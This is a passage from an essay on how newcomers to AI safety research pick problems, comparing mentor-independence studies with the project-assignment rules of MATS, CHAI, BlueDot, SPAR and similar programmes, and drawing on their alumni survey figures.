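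*Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (Rosenfeld and Maksimov, 2022) found that people who stopped publishing with their advisor almost immediately after graduating averaged 2,311 citations five years later, compared with 1,622 for those who kept publishing with the advisor. Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should generally stop, and "the sooner - the better". But their comparison starts after the PhD, when Shah would already expect people to trust their own judgement. Even the most independent group had written 49% of its PhD papers with the advisor, compared with 69% for the least independent group.

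*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the closest study to the question of how far to move from a mentor's work. It covers over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. To measure the distance between two people's topics, the researchers linked papers that later work cited together and counted the steps from the mentee's papers to the mentor's. Mentees at a moderate distance had more citations than those who stayed very close or moved very far away. The pattern held when the researchers compared the text of the papers instead.

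The mentees who eventually surpassed their mentors typically began with topics their mentors had worked on but didn't specialise in, and later added their own. A newcomer could copy this by asking a mentor about side projects or questions the mentor never had time to pursue. The mentor would still know enough to give good feedback, and the newcomer would have more room to make decisions.

However, these results probably overstate the benefits of independence, because Xing and colleagues tested the pattern on people with careers of at least 30 years, which excludes anyone who struck out alone early and then left academia. The results also depend on what counts as success. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had a mentor during their PhD and another afterwards.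 Trainees were more likely to get an independent position if they combined ideas from two mentors with dissimilar work. But among those who got one, people whose research resembled their PhD mentor's went on to train more researchers. None of these studies measures whether the research was useful to the world, which is what most people entering AI safety care about.

### When AI writes the code

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, weaken one reason to postpone choosing a problem. When programming takes up most of a newcomer's time, it makes sense to learn it on a problem someone else picked. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* recommends that newcomers let AI write all the code during a 30-hour research sprint. They can then use the time to develop research taste by choosing experiments, forming hypotheses and learning from surprises.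 Nanda saw a striking improvement within six months among the newcomers he mentors, and attributed a good part of it to better language models.

Faster coding doesn't make a beginner's failed experiments easier to interpret, though. BlueDot suggests asking the model to summarise its code and questioning it until the beginner is confident the code does the right thing. But if the code is based on a misreading of the experiment, the model's explanation may be wrong too, so beginners should also check results by hand or show them to someone experienced.

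Newcomers who leave the coding to agents may also lose a way of acquiring taste. Osmani (2026), writing about software developers in *Earning taste and judgment*, credits almost all of his own taste to thousands of repetitions of routine work such as fixing bugs. Now that agents do that work, he thinks junior developers have to acquire taste deliberately. If the same is true of research, a newcomer who passes a mentor's plan to an agent and reports the results will learn little. They would do better to take over some of the decisions early, starting with which experiment to run next, while the mentor can still correct them.

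## How do MATS, CHAI and other programmes divide the choice?

### How MATS works

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. Its summer 2026 round was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the next round, ten weeks of full-time research in Berkeley and London that ended on 4 December. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, about twice Gleave's minimum, and exchange messages between meetings. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps with planning and stuck projects.

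At MATS, each mentor or group of mentors runs a stream with its own research agenda, and applicants can apply to as many streams as they like within the research areas that advance them. According to the programme's *Frequently asked questions*, streams and applicants then rank each other, and a matching process produces one offer per person.

Fellows therefore settle much of their topic before they arrive, by deciding where to apply, though they don't always get their first choice. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 37% of the 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026 joined their first-choice stream and 61% joined one of their top three. Another 17% joined a stream they hadn't listed, often because they hadn't submitted a list.

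### Who picks the project?

MATS lets each stream decide who chooses the project, and the streams' rules differ widely. Asymmetric Security, a company that responds to cyberattacks, wanted fellows to build benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity. Its entry in the MATS stream list reads, "We will assign the project direction; scholars will have significant tactical freedom." Outsiders can't see the company's data on real attacks, so a newcomer could hardly have designed the project alone.

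The mentor of a stream on AI control proposes several projects by default, and fellows can pitch their own. AI control covers ways of monitoring AI systems that might be working against their users. This arrangement reverses the roles in Shevlane's ten-idea list, because the mentor comes up with the ideas and the newcomer chooses among them.

In the Anthropic stream, which many mentors share, researchers pitch projects in a session at the start of the programme, and fellows can pitch too. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out and look for early signs of trouble before they submit their preferences. From the second week they work on an assigned project, and whoever pitched it becomes the main mentor, with the final say on its key milestones. A similar shared stream in MATS's *Summer 2026* drew pitches from dozens of researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere.

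A trial week gives fellows some feedback on a project before they choose it. They can learn whether the code runs, whether the first results look odd, and whether they enjoy the work, but a week is too short to show whether the project matters for safety.

Other mentors talk the options through with each fellow. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, mentor and fellow decide together, based on the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences. In the theory stream described in MATS's *Stream overview*, the mentor discusses a few problems with each fellow, who works on each for a while and is expected to concentrate on one by the third week. That could take up a fifth of a ten-week programme, but it lets the fellow compare the problems after trying each one.

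Fellows have the most freedom in some of the newer areas. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn round gave them "wide latitude" to define a project, including ideas the mentor hadn't considered, as long as the mentor agreed it was useful and feasible. MATS also has a track called *Founding and Field-Building* for people who want to start organisations. One stream in it offers "full freedom" to those building a product or organisation, but steers its generalists towards a project that matches job candidates with companies.

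A mentor can give a fellow more freedom without giving them less time. The biosecurity mentor planned two half-hour meetings a week, and Asymmetric Security planned one hour-long meeting. But the biosecurity mentor offered strategic guidance and refused to debug code, so a fellow there would already need the skills to do the technical work.

Arthur Conmy, who mentors fellows on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), highly values fast execution in a fellow. He also values a good sense of what to do next, but he likes being closely involved and finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. This division of work makes sense if the aim is to finish good research in ten weeks, because a fast fellow can rely on Conmy for much of the judgement. It is less clearly the best way to teach judgement, unless the fellow also learns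 why Conmy steered as he did.

### How the choice passes to the fellow

According to MATS's *Program Overview* for summer 2024, mentor and fellow would typically choose a research direction together, and the fellow would develop an independent one as the programme went on. About a month in, the fellow wrote a short research plan, which had to cover the project's threat model (how AI might cause the harm in question), its theory of change (how the work would help prevent that harm) and its deliverables. Fellows who showed promise as independent researchers could then be considered for an extension of about four months.

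In the plan, a fellow working on a mentor's problem is supposed to explain why the problem matters, which is much of what Shah wanted Bob to work out before starting on robustness. The fellow could still copy the mentor's explanation.

Most of this still applies, though more loosely. MATS still promises increasing independence during the programme and says that fellows "traditionally" submit a research plan midway through. The extension is now longer, at six to twelve months. To get one, a fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one. In a January 2026 post for applicants, MATS said that about 75% of all fellows continue and that it expects them to work "with high autonomy" by then.

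A fellow who spends ten weeks in the main programme and six months in the extension does more than 70% of their MATS research in the extension. Someone who began on an assigned project could therefore be making most of the decisions within three months, sooner than under Shah's three-year rule. However, fellows need an endorsement to get the extension, so they have a reason to stay close to what their mentor likes, at least until they have secured it.

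The research plans don't seem to show who is ready for that autonomy. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (the abbreviations stand for two names for the plan) compared reviewers' scores for the plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows in three cohorts. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations with later publications were close to zero. Reviewers and mentors may have been looking for different things, and a plan can help its writer even if its score predicts nothing. One former fellow complained that the plan and a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research.

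In the winter 2026 round, people could also apply to MATS with a problem of their own, though MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that this would probably be more selective than applying under a mentor. The winter 2027 version no longer lists this option, so newcomers with their own idea now have to find a stream that is open to pitches.

### CHAI, BlueDot and other programmes

CHAI, where Shah did his PhD, runs internships of 12 to 16 weeks and accepts applicants with or without a project in mind. According to its call for applications (CHAI, 2023), most interns are interested in AI safety in general but have no particular project in mind. They write a cover letter about their interests and goals, and CHAI uses the interviews to match them with a mentor who already has a suitable project idea. Applicants with a project in mind instead send a research proposal and say what kind of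 mentorship they want.

The second route lets interns bring their own problem and still get a mentor. Mentors differ in how much they welcome this. In a list of CHAI mentors, Bhaskar Mishra offers interns the choice of joining ongoing projects or pursuing new directions within his area. Karim Abdel Sadek would also supervise other ideas that he might find interesting.

Many CHAI mentors are PhD students or postdocs. By Shah's three-year rule, a mentor in the fourth year of a PhD should only just be starting to trust their own intuitions. Such a mentor will usually know the literature and methods far better than the intern does, but their sense of which problems matter deserves less deference than a professor's.

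By contrast, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has encouraged participants to come up with their own projects. In an older list of project ideas for its alignment course, it explained that trying to do so would be good practice in thinking through and prioritising safety work. Participants could use the list for inspiration or as a fallback, and could adapt anything on it. BlueDot was less keen on beginners taking up broad strategy questions, because they know too little about the field.

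The current version, BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, takes 25 hours. Participants meet with about eight peers and an expert for an hour each week, and the mentorship focuses on scoping and refining each participant's own idea. Many extend a published paper or improve existing research code, which leaves them less to decide.

BlueDot and MATS disagree less than it might seem, because their projects differ so much in length. Ten weeks at MATS is 400 hours of work, 16 times as long as a BlueDot sprint, so a bad choice of project wastes far more time there. A beginner could try several BlueDot-sized projects, learn something from each, and still spend less time than a MATS fellow stuck with one bad idea.

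Governance programmes tend to leave fellows more choice. In the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), fellows carry out a research project of their choice under expert guidance. This fits Ngo's advice on governance but adds supervision.

Some programmes ask newcomers to choose among other people's projects. At SPAR, a part-time research programme, people apply to individual projects posted by mentors. In autumn 2025 the most popular project got 249 applications and the least popular got five. AI Safety Camp invites people with some research experience to propose and lead projects, then recruits teams for the ones it accepts. A newcomer there may be working under someone only a little more experienced.

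### What happened to the fellows?

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It is harder to determine what they think they gained from the programme.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. When asked how the programme had helped them, respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. The last three, which mainly concern careers, had 75 mentions in total. The survey is therefore at least as strong evidence that mentored programmes help careers as that they teach research. It also didn't separate skill at choosing problems from skill at coding or running experiments.

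In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS asked more directly about mentors. It received responses from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of those it could have reached. Of these, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Mentors with very little time or less mentoring experience generally provided less value, as Shah's emphasis on feedback would suggest.

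The most detailed figures on learning are older still, from winter 2023-24, when MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. Fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable element of the programme. They also judged that their research taste had improved by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale, less than their technical depth (1.53) and breadth of knowledge (1.93). People are poor judges of their own taste, and someone who has spent months learning to agree with a mentor may feel that their taste has improved even if it hasn't.

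None of these figures can show that assigned problems teach better than chosen ones, partly because MATS picks people who were likely to do well anyway. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for its summer round, an offer rate of roughly 5%. It also tests some applicants for research taste, which mentors are supposed to teach. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked applicants who exceeded expectations on the test about four times as often as those who fell below them. The alumni surveys add further selection bias, since successful and enthusiastic people are more likely to reply.

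The other reason is that there is no comparison group. In winter 2023-24, 24% of fellows said that without MATS they would most likely have done independent alignment research with no mentor, but nobody knows how they would have done. Following the roughly 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would help, because they were probably much like the weakest applicants who got in. But that would measure the effect of MATS as a whole, including its housing, funding and contacts. To learn whether it matters who picks the problem, a stream would have to take fellows who were happy either way, randomly assign half of them a mentor's project, let the others choose their own, and give both groups equal mentoring.

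Mentors might prefer to assign problems because this helps their own projects, even if fellows would learn more by choosing. In the winter 2023-24 survey, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would take time away from those projects, but progress on them was also one of the most common benefits mentors reported. A mentor who assigns part of their own agenda gets back some of the time they spend on the fellow.

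### Writing a first paper alone

MATS turns away most of its applicants, and some of them decide to write a paper alone to strengthen their next application. This is usually a bad plan. A typical paper at a big machine learning conference might take three junior authors 15 to 20 hours a week each for four months, plus 2 to 5 hours a week from a senior author. One person doing all that work full-time would need roughly five to six and a half months. They would also have to pick an important and solvable problem, and they might not learn that they had picked badly until they showed someone a draft.

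Few papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have only one or two authors. This is weaker evidence against working alone than it looks, because most researchers work in groups anyway and it doesn't show how often solo submissions are rejected. The workload and slow feedback of working alone are better reasons for a newcomer to join a part-time team fellowship such as SPAR. Solo work is still useful for learning the basics, replicating papers and doing projects of a week or two.

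A team fellowship may even be a better route to a first publication than one-to-one supervision by a senior scientist. Someone who writes to a scientist directly might get one to three hours of attention a week, at least as much as many MATS fellows get, but would have to do nearly all the work themselves. Teammates can supply missing skills, answer questions the same day and notice when somebody stops making progress. 82% of MATS alumni valued their peers highly, which suggests that this kind of help matters.

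A team is less clearly better for learning to choose problems. In a group of four, a strong programmer may spend four months writing code while the mentor and a more confident teammate make the decisions. Someone supervised one-to-one has to propose the next step every week and gets the supervisor's feedback on it. Newcomers who join a team can get some of the same practice by asking to plan an experiment themselves, or by using Nanda's prediction exercise in team meetings.
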